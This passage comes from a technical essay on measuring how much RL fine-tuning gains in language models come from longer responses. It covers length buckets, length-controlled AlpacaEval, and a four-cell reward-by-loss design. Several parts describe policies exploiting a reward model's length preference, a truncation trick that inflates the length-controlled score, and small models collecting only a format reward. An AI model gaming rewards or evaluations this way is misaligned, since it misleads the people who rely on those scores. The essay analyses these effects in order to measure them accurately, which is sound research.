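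The totals in this table don't match the average rewards that the same paper reports for the policies before and after PPO, which imply gains of 0.70 on WebGPT, 0.69 on Stack and 1.10 on RLCD. Dividing the same non-length gains by these implied gains would leave WebGPT at about 2%, but move Stack to about 70% and RLCD to about 23%. The ranking of the three datasets stays the same, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

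NRG also measures gains in the learned reward, which is not the same as quality. If the reward model mostly tracks length, NRG will be low even if the responses improved in ways the reward model can't detect. Replacing the average reward in each bucket with a win rate or accuracy makes the same calculation a test of quality.

### The overlap condition

A bucket contributes to NRG only if both policies have responses in it. On WebGPT, the SFT model averages 100 tokens and the PPO policy 230, so few lengths occur in both. The comparison there depends on the SFT model's longest responses and the PPO policy's shortest ones, which aren't typical of either policy. Every method that adjusts for length after the fact has the same limitation, because it can only compare policies at lengths they both produce.

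Singhal and colleagues noticed the lack of overlap on WebGPT and Stack, and repeated the analysis on a policy they had trained with the higher KL coefficient of 0.12. On WebGPT, the average length dropped to 120 tokens, as intended. But the total reward gain also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.20, while NRG rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. NRG's share of the total gain rose from 2.0% to 15.1% mostly because the total shrank.

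On Stack and RLCD, the higher coefficient barely changed the lengths. The rerun also trains a different policy, so it can show what PPO gains when its responses stay short, but not how good the original policy's long responses would have been at 100 tokens.

Anyone who reports this comparison should also report how much of each policy's output it covers. With 500 responses per policy, for example, one could use only the length buckets that hold at least 20 responses from each policy, and give the percentage of each policy's responses that fall in them. If that is 15% for the trained policy, the result applies only to that share of its responses.

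### Regression in the first RLHF papers

Regression uses all the responses, including those at lengths that only one policy produces, but it requires an assumption about how preference changes with length.

The method goes back to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. People tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies converged to the longest length allowed, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

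To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries a person prefers. Its inputs are which two policies are being compared and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted preference between two summaries of equal length. The correction lowered people's preference for the trained policies over human-written reference summaries by about 5%, but the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

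This was a favourable case, because the task limited summaries to between 24 and 48 tokens. Lengths could differ by at most a factor of two, so the regression rarely extrapolated to lengths that a policy never produced.

The paper's results on news articles show how much length matters. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy, trained only on Reddit posts, wrote summaries averaging 175 characters, while T5, a model fine-tuned on news summaries, averaged 316. People rated the summaries from 1 to 7, and a straight line fitted to their ratings against length rose by 0.87 points per 100 characters for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy and by 1.28 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

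If we extend both lines to 316 characters, the larger policy's rating rises from 5.25 to about 6.5 and the smaller one's from 4.86 to about 6.8. Both would beat T5's 5.92, and the smaller policy would beat the larger. These results are hard to believe because 316 characters is more than four standard deviations above each policy's average summary length, with a standard deviation of only 30 characters. Stiennon and colleagues don't extend the lines this far. They conclude only that their policies would probably have scored higher with longer summaries.

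*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares policies trained on human and AI feedback. To correct for length, it fits a separate regression for each pair of policies, with the ratio of their lengths as the only input. Summaries averaged 164 characters with AI feedback, 161 with human feedback and 132 for the SFT model. The comparison between the two trained policies therefore needed hardly any correction, but their lead over the SFT model depended much more on the fitted curve. The paper calls the method imperfect because it assumes that the regression has learned the right relationship between length and preference.

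### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known version is from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. A model's win rate is the average probability with which a judge, GPT-4 Turbo, prefers its responses to those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, they fit

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

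where s is the standard deviation of the length differences over the instructions. The θ terms stand for the general strength of the two models, φ for the effect of length, and γ for how difficult the instruction is for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so each further token of difference matters less. The length-controlled win rate leaves out the φ term and averages the prediction over all instructions.

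For instance, let θ_m − θ_b be −0.4, φ be 0.8 and the instruction term be 0. On an instruction where the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61 and the predicted win probability is 55%. Without the length term, the probability would be 40%.

The correction makes the score much less sensitive to response length. When Dubois and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, the correction raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote about a third less than the baseline, from 29.0% to 40.4%. It lowered the win rate of a Mistral model trained with direct preference optimization, which wrote about 28% more than the baseline, from 34.9% to 30.0%.

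They also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the responses of two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). It is also weak evidence about the comparison that matters here, because ranking 38 models that differ widely in ability is easier than measuring whether PPO improved one SFT model by three points at equal length.

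### When the regression fails

The overlap condition applies to this formula too. Suppose a trained policy always writes about 1,000 tokens more than the baseline, and the difference has a standard deviation of 200. The tanh term is then almost exactly 1 on every instruction, so the length term is effectively the constant φ, and only its sum with θ_m − θ_b affects the fit. A raw win rate of 58% corresponds to a sum of 0.32. The length-controlled win rate is 58% if that sum is all θ_m − θ_b and 50% if it is all φ, and both fit the data equally well.

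Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on large values of φ, so the fit attributes the win rate to the policy first and only the remainder to length. The correction matters most for a policy that never writes short responses, but the length-controlled win rate for such a policy will therefore tend to stay near the raw win rate.

They introduced the penalty to prevent a trick that they tested on GPT-4's responses. They cut most of the responses to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the poor results to shortness. The penalty lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%.

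A simpler score, which averages the win rate on responses longer than the baseline's with the win rate on shorter ones, rose by 40.8 points under the same trick. The win rate on longer responses counts for half the score, so a few good long responses can raise it a lot. A policy that learns to give one-line replies to prompts it can't handle would produce a similar pattern without anyone deliberately truncating its responses.

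Runaway responses cause a different problem, because they inflate s. If half of a policy's responses exceed the baseline by 20,000 characters and the other half by 1,000, s is 9,500. The tanh term for the ordinary responses is then about 0.10, compared with 0.76 if s were 1,000. Runaway responses can therefore leave a policy's ordinary responses almost uncorrected.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, report a run in which the length-controlled score may have been misleading. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20 combinations of preference data and training objective, and reported the changes in length and score for each. In the run in question, responses grew by 10,001 characters on average and the length-controlled score rose by 1.87 points. On MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, the run's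 best checkpoint scored 6.5 points below the starting model on one version of the test and 1.65 above it on another. They report only the average length, so we can't tell whether a few responses that never stopped caused the growth. They say the length-controlled score may not be robust, and rely mainly on MixEval-Hard.

A model's length-controlled win rate can also change when only its length instructions change. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey word limits. That model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% as the limits in the prompt varied.

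The paper treats this as a way to manipulate the score. I think that is only partly fair, because the strictest limits may leave no room for things the user needs, and a good measure should penalize that. Still, six points is as large as many of the gains that papers report. If a trained policy writes longer responses than its SFT model and scores three points higher after length control, the change in length could account for the difference.

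### Length is itself an effect of training

Adjusting for something fixed before training, such as the prompt, is safe, but training changes length. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which in turn affects the judge's decision. They want to estimate what remains of the model's effect with length held fixed. Regression can do that only if nothing else influences both length and quality, and prompt difficulty usually does.

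In the following example, each policy answers 100 easy and 100 hard prompts, and gives good answers to 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. Training has added 100 tokens of padding to every response and changed nothing else.

| Length | SFT model | Trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | Easy prompts, 80% good | No responses |
| 200 tokens | Hard prompts, 40% good | Easy prompts, 80% good |
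| 300 tokens | No responses | Hard prompts, 40% good |

Overall, 60% of each policy's answers are good, but at 200 tokens, the only length both policies produce, the trained policy leads by 40 points. Comparing at equal length makes padding look like a large improvement because the SFT model's long responses are its responses to hard prompts.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the lengths are the same as before, but the prompts with longer responses are open-ended and have an average reward of 0.6 before training, while the others average 0. Training then raises the reward on every prompt by 0.3 for reasons unrelated to length. At 200 tokens, the SFT model's responses are to the open-ended prompts and average 0.6, while the trained policy's are to the other prompts and average 0.3. The trained policy appears to have lost 0.3, although it gained 0.3 on every prompt. The 2.0% on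 WebGPT could therefore be too low or too high, since the buckets pool responses to different prompts.

Comparing responses to the same prompt removes this error. An experimenter can sample 16 responses per prompt from each policy, pair responses from different policies whose lengths differ by less than 10%, and compare quality within the pairs. In the example above, no prompt would yield a pair, so the experimenter would correctly conclude that the data can't answer the question. AlpacaEval already compares two responses to the same instruction, and the difficulty term helps further. But φ is still estimated from how the length difference varies between instructions, and a policy may write its longest responses to the instructions it handles worst.

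Matching responses by length within a prompt still leaves a selection effect. If the trained policy usually writes 400 tokens and the SFT model 200, the matched pairs contain unusually short responses from the trained policy and unusually long ones from the SFT model. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so the SFT model's long responses may be wrong more often than its typical ones, which would bias the comparison in favor of the trained policy.

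The judge's preference for length is easier to isolate, because both responses can come from one policy. Stiennon and colleagues did this to keep differences in policy quality out of the measurement. Labellers preferred the longer summary in 54.4% of pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and 56.9% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter one. These figures are an upper limit on length bias, since the longer summary may have been better.

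In the summarization study, people's overall ratings closely followed coverage, which is how much of the important information a summary includes. Covering more takes more words, so removing the effect of length also removes some real improvement. The result at equal length is therefore not the amount of quality that training added.

### Setting the length in advance

The experimenter can instead set one length for both policies to write to, so the length no longer depends on which prompts a policy finds hard.

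The simplest way to compare policies at equal length is to put a length limit in the prompt. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* adds a line to 802 AlpacaEval prompts that asks for an answer of at most a given number of words. The limit for each prompt is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is also the baseline. A response that exceeds the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a judge compares it with the baseline without seeing the limit.

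This score combines response quality with how often a model follows the length limit. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of prompts and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct exceeded it on 10.2% and won 38.5%. Among the responses that kept to the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won 29.2/50.7 = 58% and Llama won 38.5/89.8 = 43%. Llama followed the limits more often, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote better responses when it followed them. The prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo kept to the limit may have been easier, which brings back the selection problem in a milder form. A comparison between an SFT model and the policy trained from it should report both the violation rate and the win rate among compliant responses.

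A judge can also take each response's length into account. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labellers treated each summary's length in tokens as its budget and chose the summary that used its budget better. The researchers found that length then had an insignificant effect on quality, so they saw no need for a statistical correction. The method depends on labellers being able to adjust for length in their heads. A model acting as judge can be given the same instruction, but then it is worth running the expansion pairs described earlier to check that the model follows it.

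*RLAIF vs. RLHF* suggests a third method, which is to add a training loss that makes all policies write summaries of similar length. The comparison is then clean, but the policies compared are no longer the ones whose gains were in question. A length penalty can also change other behaviour, as it did in the GRPO runs where TriviaQA scores fell.

### Accuracy against tokens

For problems with checkable answers, a whole curve can replace the single comparison. For a token budget B, it gives

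$$A(B) = P(\text{the answer is correct and } L \le B)$$

where L is the response length. Stored responses are enough to compute it: count how many finished within B tokens with the right answer, for each value of B. Here are made-up values for an SFT model and a trained policy:

| Token budget | SFT model | Trained policy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
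| 2,000 | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| 4,000 | 50% | 70% | +20 points |

The trained policy is better only when it is allowed to write more than 2,000 tokens. An ordinary evaluation with a high cap would show only the 20-point gain. The gain at equal length depends on the token budget, and here it is negative at the lengths the SFT model normally uses.

On this curve, a response that reaches the right result at token 900 and then checks it until token 2,500 counts as a failure at a budget of 2,000. To allow for this, the experimenter can stop the reasoning at B tokens, insert the marker that ends it, and let the policy write its final answer. This measures how well the policy can answer after B tokens of reasoning, but it also puts the policy in a situation that did not occur in training. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to work at three different budgets, which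 gives three points on the curve from responses that the policy finished by itself.

An SFT model that stops after 2,000 tokens gets no benefit from a larger budget, so two models with the same budget may not use the same number of tokens. One remedy is to sample the SFT model several times and take the most common answer. If the trained policy uses 3,000 tokens per problem and the SFT model uses 1,000, three SFT samples use as many tokens as one trained response. Voting over three samples gives the right answer 65% to 74% of the time on a problem that the SFT model solves 60% of the time, and 22% to 36% of the time on one that it solves 30% of the time, depending on how often its wrong answers match. Voting therefore helps most where the SFT model was already fairly reliable, and a trained policy that beats it with the same total number of tokens has learned to do something useful with the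 longer response.

### Choosing a method

| Setting | Method | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains in a learned reward, from stored responses | Length buckets, matched within prompts where possible | Share of each policy's responses at lengths that both produce |
| Open-ended instructions and a model as judge | Length-controlled win rate, next to the raw one | Spread of the length differences, and responses that never stop |
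| Tasks with a natural length, such as summaries | The same word limit for both policies | Violation rates, and win rates among compliant responses |
| Problems with checkable answers | Accuracy against token budget | Whether the SFT model can make use of a larger budget |

Length buckets and regression work best for comparing an SFT model with a policy trained from it when length has grown by perhaps a quarter or less. When length has doubled, as on WebGPT, the two models' response lengths overlap too little, and setting the length in advance is the only reliable option.

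*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still uses length-controlled AlpacaEval, and reports raw and length-controlled win rates together for four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Its method, a variant of direct preference optimization that weighs each preference pair differently, improved the length-controlled win rate over a tuned baseline on two of the four. Reporting both rates is good practice because the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the length correction.

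Work on verifiable rewards more often reports accuracy alongside average length. For example, when Liu, Yin and colleagues dropped the division by length, their 7-billion-parameter model became more accurate but also wrote responses about 50% longer. We can't tell from this whether it would still be more accurate at the shorter length. The responses from the two evaluations would be enough to plot accuracy against length with and without the division and find out, without further training or sampling.

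## Combining the controls and reading the results

Each control so far changes one part of the setup and leaves the others fixed, so its result depends on those other parts. Removing the reward's length preference might shorten responses by 450 tokens in code that divides the loss by response length, but by only 300 in code that divides it by a constant. An experimenter who runs only one of these comparisons can't tell what the other would show.

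Li, Lou and colleagues changed only the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on chat prompts with GRPO and a reward model, and average response length on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. When they multiplied each reward by a factor that falls as length increases, the average ended at 1,178. The reward change therefore removed 1,165 tokens, nearly all the growth. A different loss might have removed just as much, but the experiment didn't test one. The factor also penalizes length rather than just making the reward neutral to it, so it could have offset some growth that came from the loss.

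Inspecting the reward gives even weaker evidence. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) reports that a model's responses lengthened during training, and attributes this to a reward for covering key points. Part of its argument against length hacking is that the reward has no direct length term. But a longer response can cover more points, so such a reward can favour length without a length term. The loss could also have contributed to the increase.

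### Two rewards by two losses

The remedy is to train with all four combinations of two rewards and two losses. The rewards are the actual one and a length-neutral version of it. One loss normalizes per response, and the other divides by a constant. All four runs use the same starting model, prompts, length cap and seeds. As in the single controls, they also have the same reward spread and initial gradient size.

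Here is a hypothetical result for a policy whose responses average 400 tokens before training. The cells give the final average length.

| | Per-response normalization | Constant divisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual reward | 1,000 | 700 |
| Length-neutral reward | 550 | 400 |

Write L for the final length, with A or N for the actual or neutral reward and P or C for the per-response or constant divisor. L₀ is the starting length. The growth in the ordinary run then splits into four parts:

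$$L_{AP} - L_0 = \underbrace{(L_{NC} - L_0)}_{\text{neither}} + \underbrace{(L_{AC} - L_{NC})}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{(L_{NP} - L_{NC})}_{\text{loss}} + \underbrace{(L_{AP} - L_{AC} - L_{NP} + L_{NC})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

In the example, this is 600 = 0 + 300 + 150 + 150. If the run with the neutral reward and a constant divisor had ended at 460 tokens, the "neither" part would be 60, and something common to all four runs would have caused it.

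The last 150 tokens appear only when the reward favours length and the loss divides by it. Fixing either one removes them, so they can't be attributed to either alone. If two numbers are needed, this interaction can be split equally, which gives 375 tokens to the reward and 225 to the loss. Averaging each effect over both settings of the other factor gives the same figures. The reward adds 450 tokens under per-response normalization and 300 under a constant divisor, while the loss adds 300 tokens when the reward favours length and 150 when it doesn't. The equal split is a convention. For a developer who can fix only one thing, the changes from the ordinary run are more relevant. Fixing the reward removes 450 tokens, and fixing the loss removes 300.

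The reward and the loss likely interact because the loss weights advantages that are computed from the reward. Even the 150 tokens attributed to the loss depend on the reward differing between responses.

Li, Lou and colleagues derive how a length term enters GRPO's advantage. Suppose the reward is R + λS, where R scores the task, S scores length and λ is a small weight. After GRPO subtracts the group's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, the advantage is

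$$A = \frac{(R - \mu_R) + \lambda\,(S - \mu_S)}{\sigma_{R + \lambda S}}$$

When every response to a prompt earns the same R, the first bracket is 0 and the denominator is λσ_S, so λ cancels. A length bonus of a thousandth of a point then changes the policy as much as a bonus of a whole point. Without the division by the standard deviation, the small bonus has a small effect. Dr. GRPO drops both this division and the division by length, so if it is the experimenter's second loss, this difference becomes part of the interaction.

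*DRPO* (2025) gives an example with three correct and three incorrect responses. A length penalty lowers the advantage of the longest correct response from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it. Dividing the loss by length would weaken that effect because the response is long.

The interaction is also the hardest effect to measure. If each cell has n seeds and final length has a standard deviation of s across seeds, the standard error is 2s/√n for the interaction and s/√n for each averaged effect. With s = 150 tokens and three seeds per cell, an averaged effect must be about 200 tokens to be significant in a t-test at the 5% level, and the interaction must be about 400. The example's averaged effects of 375 and 225 tokens would be significant, but its interaction of 150 tokens would need about 16 seeds per cell. Twelve runs are still more efficient than two separate controls, because every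 run contributes to both averaged effects.

### Tokens or ratios

The size of the interaction depends on the scale. It makes up a quarter of the growth in tokens, but it is much smaller when lengths are expressed as multiples of the starting length. On that scale, the four cells in the example are 2.5, 1.75, 1.375 and 1. The reward multiplies length by 1.75 and the loss by 1.375, so without an interaction they would together multiply it by 2.41. The ordinary run reached 2.5, which is 4% more.

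The sign of the interaction can also depend on whether it is measured in tokens or as a ratio. If the ordinary run had ended at 900 tokens, the interaction would be +50 tokens, but the ratio of 2.25 would be about 6% below the predicted 2.41. The two measures have opposite signs for any final length between 850 and about 962 tokens.

The choice of scale depends on the question. Tokens suit questions about compute. Ratios suit comparisons between models that start from different lengths, and mechanisms that make stopping less likely by some proportion at each step. The experimenter should choose a scale before seeing the results, and report all four lengths so that readers can use the other one.

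### Studies that come close

A brief search of recent preprints found no study that trained all four combinations. The closest studies either vary something else along with the loss or leave out a combination.

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained their vision-language model with GSPO, which divides by length, and LUSPO, which doesn't, on two selections of problems. On visual problems alone, responses collapsed under GSPO but stayed long under LUSPO. When harder mathematics problems were added, responses grew under both, and LUSPO's were always longer. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 43.6% under GSPO with either selection, against 45.6% and 45.9% under LUSPO. LUSPO therefore produced longer responses and higher accuracy on both selections. But the reward rule was the same for both, so this design can't isolate the reward's length preference.

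In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota tested three of the four combinations of loss normalization and length penalty, though with token-level normalization in place of a constant divisor. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model under per-response and token-level normalization with no length penalty, then added an adaptive length penalty of varying strength to the token-level version only. Running the same penalty with per-response normalization would have shown whether the penalty's effect depends on the loss.

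*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* varies only the reward. With plain GRPO, responses shrank to almost nothing. They grew without limit when the reward also scored the reasoning process, and stayed stable when it included both those scores and a length penalty. In this setup, the reward can evidently make responses either longer or shorter. We don't know whether another divisor would have made either change less extreme.

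### Reading the pattern

| Where responses grow | What the pattern supports | Run that separates what remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the actual reward under both divisors, but not with the neutral reward | Growth needs the reward's length preference | Several strengths of the preference, to see whether growth follows |
| With per-response normalization under both rewards, but not with a constant divisor | Growth needs the division by length | Positive advantages only, then negative only |
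| Only with the actual reward and per-response normalization together | Neither is enough alone | The same four cells without division by the standard deviation |
| In all four cells | A shared cause, or a "neutral" reward that still favours length | Constant reward with the KL penalty off, then on |
| Only in incorrect responses | Division by length, harder problems among the errors, or failure to stop | The ordinary run with a constant divisor, compared problem by problem |
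| Only in the final answer, while the reasoning stays the same | A preference for long answers, or a loose format rule | A stricter stopping rule with the reward unchanged |
| On some prompt sets, with shrinkage on others | No single verdict | Separate runs on easy and on hard problems |

Growth in all four cells is the easiest pattern to misread, because the reward may still be the cause. If the neutral reward is neutral only between equally good responses, it still favors longer ones when they are correct more often. Measuring the within-prompt slope of reward on length, at the start of training and late in it, would show whether this is happening. A rising length cap could also make responses longer in all four cells.

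Whether training appears to lengthen incorrect responses more than correct ones can depend on whether the increase is measured in characters or as a ratio. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, with R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions, leaving out truncated responses. The average correct response grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and the average incorrect one from 1,039 to 8,206. Incorrect responses gained more characters (7,167, compared with 4,344 for correct ones), but both became about eight times as long. The averages also cover different questions before and after training, because R1-Zero solved most of those that the base model had missed.

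*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested positive and negative advantages separately while training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation made responses lengthen faster and stay longer. When a run kept this division but used only positive advantages, response length followed the curve of the run without division, and with only negative advantages it followed the curve of the run with division. Early in training the model earned at most 0.1 points, for correct formatting, so the division made advantages up to 20 times larger. Large negative updates then lowered the probability of the stop token, and the model kept writing after its answer.

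That fits the measurements well, but it concerns the standard deviation and the first steps of training, so it is little evidence about division by length. It also shows that an effect of the loss can depend on the reward's scale. If the format score had been worth 1 point, dividing by the standard deviation would have enlarged the advantages far less.

The choice of prompts can determine whether responses appear to grow or shrink during training. Li, Lou and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model with GRPO on verifiable mathematics rewards. Its responses grew from 3,994 tokens to 5,006 on MATH500 but shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 on AIME 2024. The four-cell table should therefore appear once for each prompt set.

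### What counts as the reward

The split between reward and loss depends on where we decide one ends and the other begins. The earlier example had one correct response of 200 tokens, with an advantage of 0.75, and three wrong ones of 200, 2,000 and 2,000 tokens, each with an advantage of −0.25. Dividing by a constant 200 gives every token the same weight as per-response normalization does if the advantages are changed to 0.75, −0.25, −0.025 and −0.025. A reader who saw only the changed advantages would conclude that the reward penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones.

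In general, per-response normalization with a reward R and a fixed baseline b has the same first gradient as a constant divisor M with the reward

$$R' = \frac{M\,(R - b)}{|o|}$$

Liu, Chen and colleagues similarly describe GRPO as a reweighted version of the unbiased advantage. Two teams can therefore make the same update, with one reporting an optimizer bias and the other reporting a reward that favours long failures.

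The translation holds only for the first update on each batch, and R′ changes as the policy improves because the baseline b is the policy's own average reward on the prompt. This suggests a workable rule that the reward is a score that depends only on the prompt and the response and is fixed by the experimenter before training. Everything else, including division by length, is part of the optimizer.

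The rule still gives awkward answers for methods that control length. The adaptive penalty that Nohara and colleagues tested lowers the reward more for longer responses. *DRPO* leaves the reward unchanged and gives shorter correct responses a larger weight in the loss. Both aim to make correct responses shorter, yet the rule would attribute the shortening to the reward in the first case and to the optimizer in the second. Li, Lou and colleagues call their length factor a reward, but the rule would assign it to the optimizer because it depends on the average length of the other responses in the group. The adaptive penalty has the same problem, because its strength depends on the policy's current accuracy on the prompt.

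No rule removes this difficulty, but it affects only the labels. The four lengths stay the same whatever anyone calls them.

### The order of runs on a small budget

The full design can take a lot of compute. The slowest run in each of Nohara and colleagues' settings took at least 576 GPU-hours, so 12 such runs would take at least 6,900. The following order starts with the steps that are decisive and need little compute.

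1. Sample 16 responses per prompt from the starting model and compute the covariance of reward with length and with one over length, within prompts. Test the loss code on two made-up responses to find its divisor. Neither step needs training.
2. Run GRPO briefly with a constant reward and no KL penalty. If length moves, fix the code first.
3. Train the ordinary setup with three seeds. If the growth is smaller than the variation between seeds, there is nothing to explain yet.
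4. Train the opposite corner, which has the neutral reward and the constant divisor, with the same seeds.
5. Train the other two cells.
6. Run the one follow-up that the pattern calls for.
7. If the paper also claims better quality, compare the stored responses at equal length, and train on a length-only reward last.

The opposite corner comes early because it changes both factors. If responses stop getting longer there, running the other two cells can show how much each factor contributes. If the growth stays the same, a shared cause is likely, and a constant-reward run with the KL penalty on is a better use of the next GPU-hours than those two cells. The exception is when the two effects cancel. For example, if the reward adds 200 tokens and the loss removes 200, the opposite corner would look like the ordinary run. One seed of either remaining cell would reveal the cancellation.

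The budget should also allow for failed runs. Nohara and colleagues saw training diverge in both of two runs before they changed the numerical precision, and later restarted a length-penalty run that had failed. Restarting is reasonable, but if long responses make failure more likely, keeping only the runs that finish biases the lengths downwards. The experimenter should choose a restart rule in advance and apply it to all four cells.

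### From a small model to a large run

A small model may learn differently, which can even reverse an effect. In the Countdown experiments, the 1.5B and 3B models often learned to collect only the format score and stopped reasoning, so their responses suddenly became much shorter. The 7B model didn't do this. According to the paper, this is because a model that already solves the puzzle more than about a tenth of the time has no incentive to settle for the 0.1 points for format. Matching the starting success rate on the training problems is therefore a higher priority than matching the parameter count.

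The starting model's training history also matters. Nohara and colleagues measured how much length varies among responses to the same prompt, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 for the distilled 1.5B model, which had already learned to write long reasoning. Training with per-response normalization was stable on the distilled model but unstable on the base model. The researchers attribute the instability to the base model's larger differences in weight between short and long responses. The two models are about the same size, so a 1.7B base model may be a poor guide to a large distilled one.

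Settings that change with scale can matter as much as the model. Nohara and colleagues found that responses of Qwen3-1.7B-Base got shorter when they sampled 512 prompts per round and updated on 32 at a time, but longer when they sampled 64 prompts and made a single update, with the same reward and divisor. They suspect that making many updates per round widened the gap between the probabilities that the sampling and training software compute. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on training a medical model, notes that its token-level divisor is calculated from the local batch alone, so the loss varies slightly with the batch size on each device. Moving to more GPUs can therefore change the loss even if its code stays the same.

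The signs and ratios of length effects carry over to a larger model better than token counts do, but only up to the cap on response length. A policy that starts at 400 tokens can grow 2.5-fold under almost any cap, while one that starts at 10,000 would need a cap of at least 25,000. Before the large run, the experimenter should repeat the covariance measurements on the large model's responses and write down the predicted direction of each effect. The experimenter can then test these predictions by running four short branches from one checkpoint of the large run, one for each cell, for perhaps 50 steps each. The branches use far less compute than four full runs, but they can only reveal effects that appear quickly.

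### What a paper should report

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), on training a model to imitate human users, gives an almost usable description of the loss. One table lists the starting checkpoint, the cap of 1,024 tokens, the KL coefficient of 0.001, the clip range of 0.2, four responses per prompt, one pass per batch and "token mean" as the loss aggregation. The paper also gives the formula for its length penalty. However, "token mean" doesn't specify whether the code averages over a group, a batch or the part of a batch on one device.

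A paper that makes a claim about why responses grew should give at least:

- the starting length and the final length in every cell, for each seed and each prompt set, at the same training step;
- lengths of correct and incorrect responses, the share at the cap and the share that end with a stop token;
- the whole reward, including format scores, length terms and the score for a response with no answer, with its within-prompt slope on length before and after training;
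- the divisor and the set of tokens it covers, any division by the standard deviation, the clip limits, the KL coefficient and how the code estimates the penalty, and the number of updates per sampling round;
- which responses the average covers, and the sampling temperature, cap and prompt template;
- every run that failed or restarted;
- what the paper counts as the reward, and whether it splits growth in tokens or in ratios.

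It is easy to overlook which responses an average includes. When Nohara and colleagues tried a method that trains only on the shortest half of each group, its responses seemed shorter than the baseline's early in training because the logging code averaged length after discarding the longer half.
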